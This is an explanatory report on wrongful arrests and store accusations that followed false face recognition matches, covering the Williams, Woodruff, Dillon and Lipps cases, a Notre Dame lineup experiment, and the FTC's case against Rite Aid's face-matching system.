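Police arrested Williams in his driveway on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When investigators showed him the still, he held it up next to his face, and they realized he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest. The ACLU calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match.

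### Porcha Woodruff and a witness who had seen the crime

In 2023, a lineup failed even though the witness had seen the culprit. Six Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in front of her children for a carjacking. A prosecutor dismissed the case a month later, according to the ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*. Woodruff sued the detective and lost.

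The investigation began with a picture from a business's security camera of a woman looking to the side, with a hat covering her forehead and eyebrows. Police searched a gallery of arrest photos, which had held more than five million pictures several years earlier, and the software returned 73 candidates. An analyst sent the detective a 2019 photo of Woodruff as a lead. These details come from the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff's suit.

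The detective then showed a photo lineup to the victim, who picked Woodruff. The lineup used an older driver's license photo of Woodruff, rather than her latest one or the photo from the search, and it could not show that she was pregnant. Argueta and colleagues note that she was eight months pregnant when the carjacking happened, and that the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. Comparing that description with Woodruff's actual appearance would have tested the match on something other than her face, which the lineup did not do. The ACLU says the detective recognized the mistake on first seeing her in custody.

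The victim's choice deserves more weight than Johnston's, because a witness to a crime may remember things that a camera missed. But the police had found Woodruff by using software to look for someone who resembled the culprit, so a witness with a good memory of the culprit's face could pick her because of the same resemblance. After the arrest, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a lineup could "taint the photo lineup".

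Michael Oliver's wrongful arrest in Detroit followed the same pattern. Argueta and colleagues list nine American cases in which a witness picked the wrong person after a face search, but nobody knows how often this happens, because nobody has counted the lineups in which a witness correctly rejected a look-alike. Kovera reports that among nearly 17,000 real witnesses in ordinary lineups, almost 40 percent of those who picked someone picked a filler, which gives some idea of how readily witnesses guess. Police can discard such a choice, but if the witness picks an innocent suspect instead, nothing in the lineup reveals the mistake.

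### The Notre Dame experiment

Argueta and colleagues, most of them at the University of Notre Dame, tested whether a larger gallery makes that mistake more likely. The team included King, Williams's expert. They recruited 104 students and used police booking photos of Black men, the largest group in their collection. They chose eight men as suspects and used the face recognition model ArcFace to search galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images for each man's closest look-alike.

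To learn a suspect's face, each student held one photo of him and sorted eight others into two piles, four of the same man and four of other men. The student could not continue until both piles were right, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, the student saw six lineup photos one at a time and said whether each showed the man.

Every lineup for a given suspect had the same five fillers, who ranked 21st to 25th in similarity to him among the remaining candidates in the 5,000-image gallery. The sixth photo showed either the suspect or one of the three look-alikes. Each student completed six lineups, each for a different suspect. The numbers of lineups in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

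| Sixth photo in the lineup | Lineups | Students picked that photo | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true suspect | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Students picked the look-alike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the look-alikes from the two smaller galleries. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.004 against the smallest gallery and 0.007 against the middle one). The rate hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 images, so the results fit a jump at the largest gallery better than a steady rise with gallery size.

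Comparing the look-alike with the fillers helps explain the jump. When the look-alike came from the largest gallery, students picked each filler about 8.5 percent of the time on average and the look-alike 2.4 times as often. When he came from one of the smaller galleries, they picked him only about 1.3 times as often as a typical filler. The rise in filler choices was not significant. A lineup protects an innocent suspect by spreading a guessing witness's choices over six people, and it protects him less if he looks more like the culprit than the other five do.

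The software's scores show a similar pattern. The average similarity between suspect and look-alike was 0.18 in the smallest gallery, 0.25 in the middle one and 0.41 in the largest. Only the difference between the smallest and the largest was significant, though the difference between the middle and the largest was close to significant (p = 0.065).

The team also concludes that larger galleries make people more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence is weak. On a scale of 1 to 10, students who picked someone rated their confidence at an average of 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Only the last two averages differed significantly from each other. The averages also include students who picked fillers, so they do not measure confidence in the look-alike alone. When the true suspect was in the lineup, average confidence was 7.5, significantly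 higher than in any other condition.

### How far the results apply to real lineups

The 20.2 percent comes from only six look-alikes because, for the largest gallery, the team used six of the eight suspects. One unusually close resemblance could have raised the rate noticeably. The significance tests also treated all 622 lineups as independent, although each student judged six of them and the same faces appeared many times. The published p-values therefore probably make the results look more certain than they are.

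The comparison between galleries was also imperfect. Half of the students saw lineups with the true suspect but never saw a look-alike from the largest gallery, while the other half saw the reverse. The suspect also differed between the two halves. Some of the difference between 54.9 and 20.2 percent could therefore come from the students or the faces. However, after the team removed lineups in which a student had changed an answer, the look-alike from the largest gallery still received 18 percent of choices, compared with 7 to 8 percent for the others.

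A crime witness has a harder task than these students and would probably recognize a true culprit less often. A victim may see a moving, frightening person for a few seconds and view the lineup weeks later, whereas the students studied several photos until they could sort them correctly and waited one minute. But a victim may also remember a person's build or way of moving, and may be more careful than a student because somebody's liberty is at stake. The experiment cannot show the net effect of these differences.

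Other differences from the experiment suggest that real lineups could be worse for an innocent suspect. The Michigan gallery held about 2,000 times as many images as the experiment's largest gallery, although only some of the Michigan images showed Black men. In the experiment, the team's software chose fillers who resembled the suspect. In Williams's case, the first detective took fillers from saved photos, and Kovera considers it very likely that Williams looked more like the thief than any of them did.

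Software alone chose the look-alike in the experiment, whereas in Michigan, Coulson chose Williams from the candidates, passing over the eight images ranked above him. An examiner can remove obviously wrong candidates. But an examiner who keeps the face that looks most like the probe to a human eye may also be selecting the one most likely to mislead a witness.

People generally judge faces of another race less accurately. The results cannot show how much this contributed to the difficulty, because they cover one demographic group and the team did not record the students' race. The problem may have affected Johnston, who is white.

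### How much a witness's choice should count

Even with these limits, the results allow a rough estimate of what a detective learns when a witness picks the suspect. It depends on how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect compared with an innocent one:

odds of guilt after the pick = odds before × (share who pick a guilty suspect / share who pick an innocent one)

With the smallest gallery, the multiplier is 54.9 / 8.2, or about 6.7. With the largest, it is 54.9 / 20.2, or about 2.7. If the chance that the suspect was guilty was 50 percent before the lineup, it rises to 87 percent with the smallest gallery and 73 percent with the largest.

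| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After a pick, gallery of 500 | After a pick, gallery of 24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 73% |
| 20% | 63% | 40% |
| 4% | 22% | 10% |

The bottom row is based on a remark by James Craig, Detroit's police chief when officers arrested Williams, that face recognition used by itself would misidentify people 96 percent of the time. His figure was an impression rather than a measurement, and the right figure varies with the photograph and the gallery. But if only 4 percent of leads were right, nine out of ten people whom witnesses picked would be innocent, even with a multiplier of 2.7.

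The multipliers are uncertain. Even if every lineup counted as a separate trial, chance alone means the multiplier for the largest gallery could be between about 1.8 and 4.1. The multiplier for Johnston's choice was probably close to 1, which would leave the odds unchanged, because she already knew about the match and had no information that Coulson lacked.

A lineup with a real eyewitness is still a useful check. In about four out of five lineups that included a look-alike from the largest gallery, the student did not pick him. By the same arithmetic, a witness who does not pick the suspect lowers a 50 percent chance of guilt to about 36 percent. But if police put 100 innocent people from face searches into such lineups, witnesses would pick about 20 of them.

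### Why resemblance cannot confirm a match found by resemblance

The same choice by a witness would be stronger evidence if police had found the suspect without a face match. If an anonymous tip led them to an innocent man who looked no more like the culprit than a filler does, a witness would pick him about 8.5 percent of the time, the rate for fillers in the last row of the experiment's results. A pick would then multiply the odds of guilt by about 6.5 instead of 2.7, because the witness would be less likely to choose an innocent suspect, even though neither the witness nor the lineup procedure would be any better.

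A face search removes this advantage, because it selects people who look like the culprit. The software, then Coulson and finally Johnston selected Williams because he resembled the culprit. A detective who counts each selection as new evidence counts much of the same resemblance three times.

Evidence about where a suspect was, or what the suspect owned, does not have this weakness, because looking like the thief does not make an innocent person more likely to have been at the scene. Suppose phone records place nine out of ten culprits near the crime but only one in a hundred innocent suspects. A record that put the suspect there would multiply the odds of guilt by 90, raising a 4 percent chance to 79 percent, compared with 10 percent for a witness's choice after a search of the largest gallery.

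According to the complaint, Detroit police could have made such checks in the Williams case. Bussa suspected the same thief had robbed other stores, and the police had a license plate from those thefts that had no connection to Williams. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, but nobody asked him before the arrest where he had been.

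## Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps, arrested for crimes far from home

Robert Williams lived near the store that the thief robbed, but Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where police said he had been. Angela Lipps lived in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles from the North Dakota banks she was accused of defrauding. In both cases, police could have exposed the false match before the arrest by finding out where the suspect had been at the time of the crime.

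### A photograph of a screen

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer viewed the surveillance footage and attached two phone photographs to his report, apparently of the computer screen playing the footage. This account comes from the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), which opened Dillon's suit against the city, two officers and two sheriffs in June 2026. An amended version no longer lists the sheriff who runs the search system as a defendant. Neither version has been tested at trial.

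Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, learned from the restaurant's manager, Brenda Wilson, that the man was a regular customer. In late November, O'Connell sent pictures of the man to neighboring agencies. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, searched for the face in a Florida system that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including booking and driver's license photos. Walters replied on December 15. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the pictures had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

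O'Connell called Dillon, a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, that same afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell answered, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon offered to cooperate, then phoned the Jacksonville Beach police to check the call, and whoever answered told him it sounded like a scam. He heard nothing more for eight months.

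In January 2024, Wilson viewed a photo lineup, picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure." Two days later an analyst searched for Dillon's two vehicles in the records of license plate readers, which are cameras that log passing cars. No reader in the county had recorded either vehicle on the day of the crime, the day before or the day after.

The case file then has no entries for six months. On July 31, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, citing the 93 percent match and Wilson's choice. According to the complaint, he left out the plate search, the phone call, how far away Dillon lived and Wilson's remark that the man was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day. On August 26 a deputy arrested Dillon in front of his wife. Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charge on October 24, 59 days after the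 arrest.

Some of these claims have firmer support than others. Dillon's lawyers quote O'Connell's notes, Wilson's written statement and the warrant application, but they rely on Dillon's memory for what O'Connell said on the phone. They make other claims only "upon information and belief," a legal phrase for what a party believes but cannot yet prove. Two of these are that Walters searched the phone photographs instead of a proper copy of the video, and that he sent the result without a warning or any mention of other candidates. If the first is right, the probe image lost detail in the surveillance camera and again when the officer photographed the screen.

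The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a face match as probable cause. But his own sergeant had sent the match, and O'Connell had added a lineup to it.

### What the detective already knew

Dillon's lawyers object that Wilson was busy that night and did not hear everything the man said to the girl. That matters less because police needed her to recognize his face, and she had seen him several times, unlike the security contractor in the Robert Williams case. But as in Detroit, the software had picked the suspect because he looked like the man she remembered. Her choice also fit poorly with her earlier statement that the man was a regular customer, since Dillon lived 300 miles away and was unlikely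 to be one. The application used only the part of her evidence that pointed to Dillon.

A rough calculation shows how much the omitted facts could have mattered. Suppose nine out of ten regular customers live within 50 miles of the restaurant, but only one in ten people in a statewide gallery does. A more distant address is nine times as common among innocent look-alikes as among regulars. If the match and the lineup had put the chance of Dillon's guilt at 50 percent, his address would lower it to 10 percent. Suppose also that, if Dillon were guilty, there was a 60 percent chance that his car would have passed a plate reader. Finding no record of the car would lower the chance of his guilt to about 4 percent.

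These inputs are invented. The plate search alone could not clear Dillon, because he might have come in another car or by roads without plate readers. But both facts were evidence in his favor, and the judge apparently saw neither.

An easy way to check the match was to ask Dillon for phone location data, bank records or dated photographs from November 2. He had offered to cooperate, but O'Connell seems to have discounted whatever contradicted the match. The restaurant may have had even better evidence. The man collected food without ordering at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers believe he ordered online or through the McDonald's app. If so, the company might have held his phone number or payment details, which could have identified him. The scar would have been a less certain test, because a shadowy, low-resolution picture might not show one.

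### Angela Lipps and the picture on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army ID withdrew thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, searched for the face on the ID. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), they use Clearview AI, which searches photographs collected from the internet. The software picked out a social media photo of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, according to ABC News' account of her lawsuit, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

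The West Fargo police gave Lipps's name to the Fargo police at Fargo's request. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank. They also assumed that the ID was the one used in their own May 9 case, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.

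Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, later acknowledged that the person carrying a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it. Even a correct match would not have identified the thief. If a forger had copied a picture of Lipps from the internet, the software would have matched her face correctly, but the police would still have arrested the wrong person.

A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media and driver's license photos. This is the only publicly known step that tied her to the woman in the bank. Zibolski has said investigators took other steps but did not say what they were. Lipps's lawyers contend that the two women differed in build, facial features and tattoos.

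Most of the dates below come from a police timeline published in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026). The days in custody are calculated from those dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days in custody |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Fargo police send the case to prosecutors | |
| July 1 | Prosecutors file charges and a judge issues a warrant | |
| July 14 | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee | 0 |
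| October 20 | Tennessee reports that she has waived extradition | 98 |
| October 30 | She enters the county jail in North Dakota | 108 |
| December 5 | A prosecutor tells the detective she is in custody | 144 |
| December 12 | Her lawyer offers evidence that may clear her | 151 |
| December 19 | Fargo police interview her for the first time | 158 |
| December 24 | She leaves jail, a day after the decision to drop the charges | 163 |

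The false match may not account for all 163 days. Tennessee also held Lipps over an unrelated probation violation, and officials could not say how much of the delay it caused, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. The 55 days in North Dakota are easier to attribute to the match. A court set bond at $100,000, which she could not pay, and 36 of those days passed before anyone told the detective she was there.

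Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the case 11 days after her lawyer told them he had evidence. Interviewing her in June would have taken the police little effort. It might have alerted a guilty suspect, but she could not have erased a bank's records. Nobody seems to have been responsible for checking where she had been. The detective sent the file to prosecutors, they and the judge reviewed what was in it, and the Tennessee jail held Lipps for another state.

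Distance from the crime was weaker evidence of innocence for Lipps than for Dillon. Zibolski described an organized scheme that trained women to commit bank fraud, and police had arrested one person from New Jersey, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). Someone in such a scheme could have traveled from Tennessee. That was a reason to keep Lipps as a lead, but it also made proof of travel the most important evidence missing from the file. Her lawyers have seen no sign that officers looked for it.

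### The chief's defense and later apology

When the case became public in March 2026, Zibolski said he did not believe his department had made mistakes. In WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*, he said that the face match was not the only reason for the case and that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause.

That defense depends on what the prosecutor and the judge knew. The charging documents stated that face recognition had identified the woman in the surveillance videos, according to FOX 29, but West Fargo had searched only the ID photo. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), Lipps's lawyers allege that Lucas Heck, the detective who requested the warrant, did not disclose where the match came from or explain that it was only a lead. If that is true, neither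 the prosecutor nor the judge could have caught the error from the file.

On March 24, Fargo Police Chief Zibolski admitted errors. He said he had learned only the previous Thursday that West Fargo had not searched with the surveillance pictures. He apologized to the public for the damage to its trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*. By then, his department had sent all the surveillance pictures to the state's intelligence center, and other names had emerged. Fargo's detectives had thought this search was already done, but it came about ten months after the crimes.

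West Fargo's chief, Pete Nielsen, replied that the agency receiving a lead has to check it. His detectives had charged nobody over the incident in their city because they lacked evidence, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. Leaving the check to the receiving agency is reasonable only if that agency knows what the sender searched.

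Lipps lost her home and car while she was in jail. In September 2026 she sued the city and Heck for $10 million, alleging false arrest and malicious prosecution. As of December 2, Fargo had denied all her allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would stop her from bringing the same claims again, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

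Prosecutors had dropped the charges against Lipps without prejudice, so they could still refile them. One of her lawyers complained that the authorities had never formally cleared her, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026).

### Kimberlee Williams and a match that arrived by email

Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Her case shows how a match can seem stronger as it passes between agencies. The account comes from Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, which has written to three Maryland police departments on her behalf.

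In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. A member of the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photo. The investigator told police in Montgomery County that "facial recognition software" had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the Montgomery County case.

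The next table follows the information in all three cases. Several entries rest on the accounts of the arrested people's lawyers.

| Case | What the searcher could see | What the detective received | What the judge received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon | The quality of the picture and the other candidates | A "93% match" | The "93% match" and a lineup choice |
| Lipps | The picture came from a fake ID | Her name as a possible suspect | A face match to the woman on video |
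| Williams, first county | The picture, the software and its results | Her name, from "facial recognition software" | No mention of face recognition |
| Williams, other counties | The same search | Word that someone had "recognized" her | No mention of face recognition |

The wording sent to the last two counties was especially misleading, because "recognized" suggests a witness who knew Williams. Detectives could also mistake another county's suspicion of her for separate evidence. Suppose the original match had a 20 percent chance of being right. A detective who thought the other county's suspicion multiplied the odds of guilt by ten would put the chance at 71 percent. The chance would still be 20 percent, because the other county suspected her because of the same match.

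Police in all three counties compared photos of Williams and the suspect and thought the two women looked similar. None of them looked into whether Williams could have been in Maryland, which might have taken a few minutes because her social media posts carried location tags from Oklahoma. No one investigated the name on a fraudulent check used in one of the crimes, either.

In two of the counties, the origin of the match had been lost, so detectives had little reason to suspect that software had produced the name. That helps explain the failure there, but not in Montgomery County, where police knew about the software and could have asked who had run the search.

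### What Fargo changed

Fargo had no formal policy on face recognition when it investigated Lipps. Zibolski issued a temporary order on March 20, 2026, and the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) replaced it five days later. Officers may now send pictures only to approved intelligence centers, such as the state's and the FBI's, and not to other police forces or private services. They need a supervisor's approval for each search and should submit every picture of the unknown person from an incident.

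A supervisor must also review any case involving face recognition before it goes to a prosecutor and make sure that independent evidence supports the match. In Lipps's case, such a review would have made someone responsible for asking whether she had traveled to North Dakota. The policy also calls for training on automation bias and a monthly audit that includes case outcomes.

The ban on West Fargo's system would probably have helped less. Zibolski justified it by saying that his department does not know how West Fargo runs or oversees its software, but the state center could have searched the same fake ID and returned the same name. The instruction to submit every picture addresses that error more directly. Officers must also record who requested the search, who ran it, its approval, purpose and results, and the further steps taken to confirm the person's identity, but the list does not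 mention which picture produced a lead.

The policy's examples of further evidence include phone data and bank records, either of which could have shown that Lipps was in Tennessee. Another example is a review of social media accounts. A dated post from another state could help clear a suspect, but as far as is publicly known, the Fargo detective used Lipps's accounts only to compare faces. A supervisor who accepted that kind of comparison as further evidence could repeat the mistake while appearing to follow the policy.

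Detectives now also check the jail's booking list every day for names from their cases. This could have spared Lipps most of the 36 days she spent in the local jail before Fargo's detective knew she was there, but none of her 108 days in Tennessee.

Fargo's policy is still much more specific than the one O'Connell worked under. Jacksonville Beach already told officers to treat a match as a lead and to rely on the agency's "own identity determination." It did not tell them what evidence that determination required, so an officer could easily think a lineup was enough.

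### Automation bias or careless policing

Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* attributes Lipps's arrest to both the software and the police. The right remedy depends on which contributed more, because hiding a score from a detective may reduce automation bias but will not make a careless detective check an alibi.

Dillon's case better supports automation bias as an explanation. O'Connell was certain within hours of receiving the 93 percent figure, and neither Dillon's denial nor the plate search changed his mind. But he had also compared the faces himself, and a close resemblance could have convinced him without any score. He also requested the plate search, so he did not rely only on the software's match. If he knowingly left the plate search result out of a sworn application, that was misconduct, and automation bias would not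 excuse it.

Ordinary carelessness fits Lipps's case better. As far as is publicly known, Fargo's police had collected no evidence of an alibi before the arrest, so they had none to explain away. Zibolski put the failure down to "a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight." West Fargo's police had the same match from the same software and charged nobody, so a match does not have to lead to an arrest. The comparison is imperfect, because the two departments were investigating different incidents and may have had different evidence.

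Fargo's detectives may also have trusted their colleagues in West Fargo more than the software. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label from another person influenced volunteers as much as one from a computer. A judge who relies on a detective's sworn statement may be similarly influenced without knowing that software supplied the name.

Face recognition makes careless policing more dangerous. When a detective fails to check a neighbor's tip, the suspect usually has some connection to the place or the people involved. A face search can produce a suspect from another state whose only connection to the crime is a similar face. A detective who then only glances at the two photographs will probably not rule that person out, because the software selected them for their resemblance.

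The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had sent O'Connell the match, had a similar case in 2026. According to Dillon's lawyers, its staff described a search result as an "85% match" to Jalil Richardson, who had been at work 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The victim picked him from a lineup, and he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. This second case suggests that the problem went beyond one detective's state of mind.

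Requiring officers to find out where a suspect was at the time of the crime before they seek a warrant would help under either explanation. A careless detective would have to look for an alibi. To restrain a detective who already believes the match, the rule would also have to require that the warrant application show the judge where the suspect was, which O'Connell's apparently did not.

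## Rite Aid's store alerts and the errors nobody counted

Detective Scott O'Connell had eight months between receiving the match to Robert Dillon and the arrest, but shop staff who receive a face match usually act while the customer is still in the store. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a face-matching system without measuring how often it was wrong. Employees had followed innocent customers, searched them, told them to leave and called the police. Most of these details come from the FTC's court complaint (2023), and no trial tested them because Rite Aid settled.

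### From the gallery to an employee's phone

Rite Aid used software from two suppliers, one after the other, mostly in stores in and around large cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. It did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it. The gallery held pictures of at least tens of thousands of people. Rite Aid suspected most of them of crimes in its stores, and police had asked businesses to look out for others. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

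Rite Aid's own rules called for pictures with even lighting, both ears visible and no glasses. Employees often ignored these rules and added blurry stills from security cameras, and sometimes photographs of a video monitor. One employee told a supplier that most pictures from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many of the crimes happened at night.

A bad picture in a gallery can do more damage than a bad probe, because the software compares the gallery picture with everyone who walks in. A Rite Aid executive complained that one picture had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day an employee uploaded it. The picture came with an instruction to contact the police. In Cuellar and colleagues' experiment, poor pictures mostly caused misses, not false alerts. Rite Aid's software may have handled blur differently, or its threshold may have been too low.

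When a visitor scored above the threshold, employees received an alert on their work phones with the gallery picture, the new picture and an instruction. For most people in the gallery, the instruction was "Approach and Identify". Employees who believed the match had to approach the customer, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Other instructions were to watch the customer, escort a patient to the pharmacy or call 911 at once.

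The alerts generally did not include the similarity score, so a match barely above the threshold looked the same on the phone as a very strong one.

"Identify" meant calling out the name in the gallery before asking the customer to leave. A name could have given employees a check that did not depend on the face, but by July 2020 most people in the gallery had no name recorded. Employees reported thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a match to a nameless entry, relying only on their own impression of the two faces. Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the training materials mainly covered how to use the software, and the company rarely checked that employees had taken the course.

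In one case, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair." They called the police and asked her to leave before they realized the mistake.

### What a simple log would have shown

Rite Aid's first system had no way to record what happened after an alert. The second let employees mark a "Bad Match" or note what they had done, and company policy required them to do one or the other for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded nothing for about two-thirds of alerts. They still reported thousands of false alerts.

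With so many gaps, Rite Aid could not have worked out what share of its alerts were correct. Suppose a store receives 900 alerts and employees record outcomes for only 300 of them. If 100 of those 300 alerts were correct, the share is 33 percent among recorded alerts but could be anywhere from 11 to 78 percent across all 900. A manager could narrow that range by checking a random sample of the unrecorded alerts against store video and other evidence.

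Even without data on outcomes, Rite Aid could have found several of the failures, shown in the table, by keeping a complete log and counting the entries.

| Problem | What the log needed | What a count would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Matches far from the original incident | Locations of both stores | Over 5,000 alerts more than 100 miles from the store that had added the person |
| One person in two distant places | Time and place of each alert | Over 2,000 alerts that the same person could not plausibly have caused |
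| Bad gallery pictures | The picture behind each alert | One picture that caused nearly 5 percent of all alerts over about two months |
| No accuracy test during the first trial | Outcome of each alert | The share of false alerts, before Rite Aid expanded to more stores |
| Harsher action than instructed | Instruction and action taken | More customers told to leave than watched, when the instruction was only to watch |
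| Uneven effects | Neighborhood and score | More low-scoring alerts where Black or Asian people were the largest group |

The picture in the third row came from a store in the Bronx, New York. It caused more than 1,000 alerts between May 16 and July 2020, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of these alerts. All of those were recorded as bad matches, but the picture stayed in the gallery. Another person's picture caused more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days, and employees told several customers to leave because of it.

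Searching the whole gallery in every store adds many false alerts and very few right ones, because a Bronx shoplifter probably shops near the Bronx, while a look-alike could live anywhere. If the false match rate is 1 in 10 million and the gallery holds 20,000 people, a store with 1,000 visitors a day will get about two false alerts daily. If it searches only for 500 people from nearby stores, it will get about one every 20 days. The store would miss a thief who traveled across the country, but that seems a small loss for a pharmacy.

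### Which customers faced the greatest risk

Rite Aid put the system disproportionately in neighborhoods where white people were not the largest group. About 20 percent of all its stores were in these neighborhoods, compared with about 60 percent of its stores with face recognition. A store there was roughly six times as likely to have the system as a store elsewhere. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, its mistakes would have fallen mostly on customers in these neighborhoods.

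The evidence that the software was also less accurate for some groups is indirect. Low-scoring alerts were more often false, and alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the person in the gallery had a typically female name. This pattern fits NIST's finding that false matches are more common in some groups, but worse cameras or lighting in some stores could also have lowered the scores. A complete record of outcomes would have let Rite Aid compare the groups' error rates directly.

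The company seems not to have looked for such problems. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the system named only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance." In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother missed work because the girl was so distraught.

### Rite Aid's response and the conditions of the order

Rite Aid replied that the allegations concerned a "pilot program" in a "limited" number of stores, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. That counts in its favor, but a pilot is the best time to measure errors. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not measure them in its first trial and then expanded to more stores.

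The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which Rite Aid accepted without admitting or denying the allegations, bans the company from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years. It also requires Rite Aid to delete its pictures and any algorithms built from them. After the ban, the company can use such a system again only if it meets a long list of conditions.

Rite Aid would have to test the system before switching it on, and every year afterward, under conditions close to those in its stores, including the part employees play. The company must check matches against evidence other than the software's output, such as identity documents, and must look for differences between groups. It may not use the system without sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate.

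Staff would have to record whether each alert was wrong and what they did about it. Rite Aid would need a reasonable basis for adding anyone to the gallery, and employees would need yearly training, including on automation bias. Rite Aid would also have to notify people when it added them to the gallery or acted against them, with exceptions for safety. It would have to investigate complaints, with seven days to acknowledge each one and another 30 to answer it.

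At least once a month, Rite Aid would have to remove pictures linked to two or more wrong results. Under this rule, Rite Aid would have removed the Bronx picture, but perhaps not quickly enough to prevent 900 alerts in five days. Suspending a picture automatically after its second false alert would be faster.

The rule would also remove some good pictures if every store searched the whole gallery. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, 200 stores with 1,000 visitors a day each would produce two false alerts for an average picture in about 100 days. Five nearby stores would take about 11 years, so the rule gives a retailer a reason to keep its searches local. The order's separate tests and complaint procedure matter because the rule still depends on staff noticing false alerts.

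### Wrongly accused shoppers in Britain

Many British retailers use Facewatch, a company that runs a shared gallery of suspected offenders. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog essay, explains that store staff add most of the people in it, and that nobody has to report the incident to the police. Unlike Rite Aid, Facewatch limits where it searches for each person. A 2022 complaint to the data protection regulator put the radius at eight miles in London and 46 in very rural areas. This limit should prevent most implausible matches between distant cities, but it does not help a customer whom staff have wrongly accused near home.

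The errors in four recent cases arose in different places.

| Customer | Store | What apparently went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Byron Long, April 2025 | B&M, Cardiff | The gallery entry accused him of stealing £75 of goods on a visit when he had bought and paid for one item |
| Warren Rajah, early 2026 | Sainsbury's, London | The alert was about someone else, and staff approached the wrong man |
| Ian Clayton, February 2026 | Home Bargains | Someone had linked him to a theft he had nothing to do with |
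| Matt Arnold, August 2026 | Sainsbury's, London | Staff mishandled what the store called a valid alert |

In Long's case, the software recognized the right face, but the accusation was false. Store video confirmed that he had paid, so watching it before adding him to the gallery would have prevented the mistake. In Rajah's case, an employee looked back and forth between her phone and his face, then nodded to her colleagues. Rajah later sent Facewatch his passport and a photo to show that he was not on its list, according to The Independent. *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reports that Arnold had scanned his loyalty card at the checkout. Staff might have been able to use the card to check his name against the gallery entry, if the entry included a name.

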